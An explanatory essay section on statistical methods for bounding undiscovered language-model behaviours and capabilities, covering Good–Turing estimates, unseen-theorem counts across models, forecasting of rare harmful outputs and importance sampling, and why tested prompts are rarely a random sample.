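The calculation covers one ability that the tester would recognise at once. Williams and colleagues needed a bound for kinds of misbehaviour that they could not name in advance. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total risk of missing one below 5%, they allowed a risk of 0.5% for each. They then looked for the smallest rate r that satisfies

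P(fewer than 10 instances in N samples) ≤ 0.05 / 10

An audit of about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT use after the release of GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of misbehaviour. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of samples would appear 20 times on average in a set of that size, and rarely fewer than ten times. Under these assumptions, the result rules out new kinds of misbehaviour above that rate. A behaviour just below it could still occur almost 2,900 times in 100 million conversations.

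### Estimating the chance of something new

A search that keeps finding new things has probably not found them all. The Good–Turing estimate turns this idea into a number. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, which Good wrote up in 1953. If n₁ kinds of thing have appeared exactly once in n random observations, then

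chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / n

If 1,000 random probes of a model reveal many kinds of skill, 40 of which appear exactly once, the next probe has about a 4% chance of revealing a new kind.

The estimate works because kinds seen once are about as rare as many of those not seen at all. If a kind turns up with probability p on each probe, it adds on average

p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

to n₁/n. It adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the chance that the next probe shows something new, because it must be absent from all n probes and then appear. The two amounts differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare kind.

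A 4% chance could mean that 40 kinds remain, each appearing once in 1,000 probes, or that 4,000 remain, each appearing once in 100,000, so the number of remaining kinds is still unknown. Someone also has to decide what counts as one kind. Addition and subtraction could be two skills or one, and the choice changes n₁. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the estimate to the situations a machine learning system meets in use, treats this choice as a key step.

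The estimate can also be off by chance. A bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) implies that with 1,000 probes, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the true value at 95% confidence. The bound holds even in the worst case, and the error is usually much smaller.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the same estimate to software developers who want to know how likely users are to encounter an undiscovered bug. They call it an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but a single estimate can be too low. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time.

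### Counting the theorems a model has not named

Related formulas estimate how many new kinds a longer search would find. *The Statistical Compass* is one of several accounts of the method's best-known use, in which the statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted treated Shakespeare's works as a sample of the words he knew. If n₂ kinds appeared exactly twice, n₃ three times and so on, a second sample of the same size should contain about

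n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …

new kinds. With 40 kinds seen once, 15 seen twice, 6 seen three times, 2 seen four times and none seen more often, that is 29. For a sample t times as large, the terms become tn₁, t²n₂, t³n₃ and so on. When t is large, a small accident in the counts can change the result enormously, so statisticians reduce the weight of the later terms.

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used this method to estimate how much language models know but have not yet written. They asked models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear if they collected 100 times as many answers.

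| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share already named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

The estimate reverses the order of some models. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues write that models typically express only 20% to 50% of what they know. But in their tests on theorems and diseases, only 15 of 36 results were 50% or lower, and one reached 100%.

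The totals are also doubtful as measures of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a much stronger model than Mistral 7B and has almost certainly learned more than 201 theorems. It probably gave the same well-known names repeatedly. The method estimates how many theorems a model would eventually list in response to this prompt, which may exclude theorems it could explain if asked. The items in one answer also aren't independent, since a model listing 20 theorems tends to avoid repeats.

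### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers can also estimate how often a behaviour will appear at a much larger scale, if they can name it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied harmful behaviour such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They measured the probability q that each prompt would produce the behaviour, rather than checking one answer per prompt. Prompts with q = 0.1% and q = 0.0001% will both usually look safe in a one-answer test, but the first is 1,000 times more likely to produce the behaviour.

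They converted each probability into a score:

z = −log(−log q)

The score rises with q. Among the riskiest prompts, it follows a simple pattern, in which the highest score to expect among n prompts is roughly

u + v log n

The researchers fitted a line with constants u and v to the ten highest scores in a small test, then used it to forecast the highest score in a much larger set.

Forecasts of misuse that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt, made across a wider range of test sizes, came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Their average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases.

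*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes rare answers to a given prompt easier to study by altering the model so that it produces them more often. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a case. Adding up these fractions and dividing by the number of answers sampled estimates the original model's rate, usually with far fewer samples than testing the original directly.

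Both methods could measure useful abilities as well as harmful behaviour, but they can't be used to discover an ability, because someone has to decide in advance which answers count.

### Why the prompts are rarely a random sample

All of these estimates assume that the tested prompts come from the same population as the ones researchers care about, and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues explicitly require this. The tasks researchers choose for a benchmark are not a random sample of what users will ask, and neither are the most striking demonstrations on social media, which lead many people to try the same thing.

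Automated searches have the same problem. Around 20% of the tasks that GPT-4o proposed in Lu and colleagues' experiment were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was clearly unfinished. But GPT-4o was searching for new tasks, so its proposals do not show how often an ordinary user would come across something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar point about programs that test software with random inputs. A bug that such a program rarely triggers might be on the sign-in screen, where almost every user will encounter it.

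Even a random sample of prompts covers only the conditions under which researchers test the model. GPT-5.4 solved none of EsoLang-Bench's Whitespace problems without tools and all of them as an agent. Testing it on more random prompts without tools would have made the estimate of its failure rate more precise, but would not have shown what it could do with tools.
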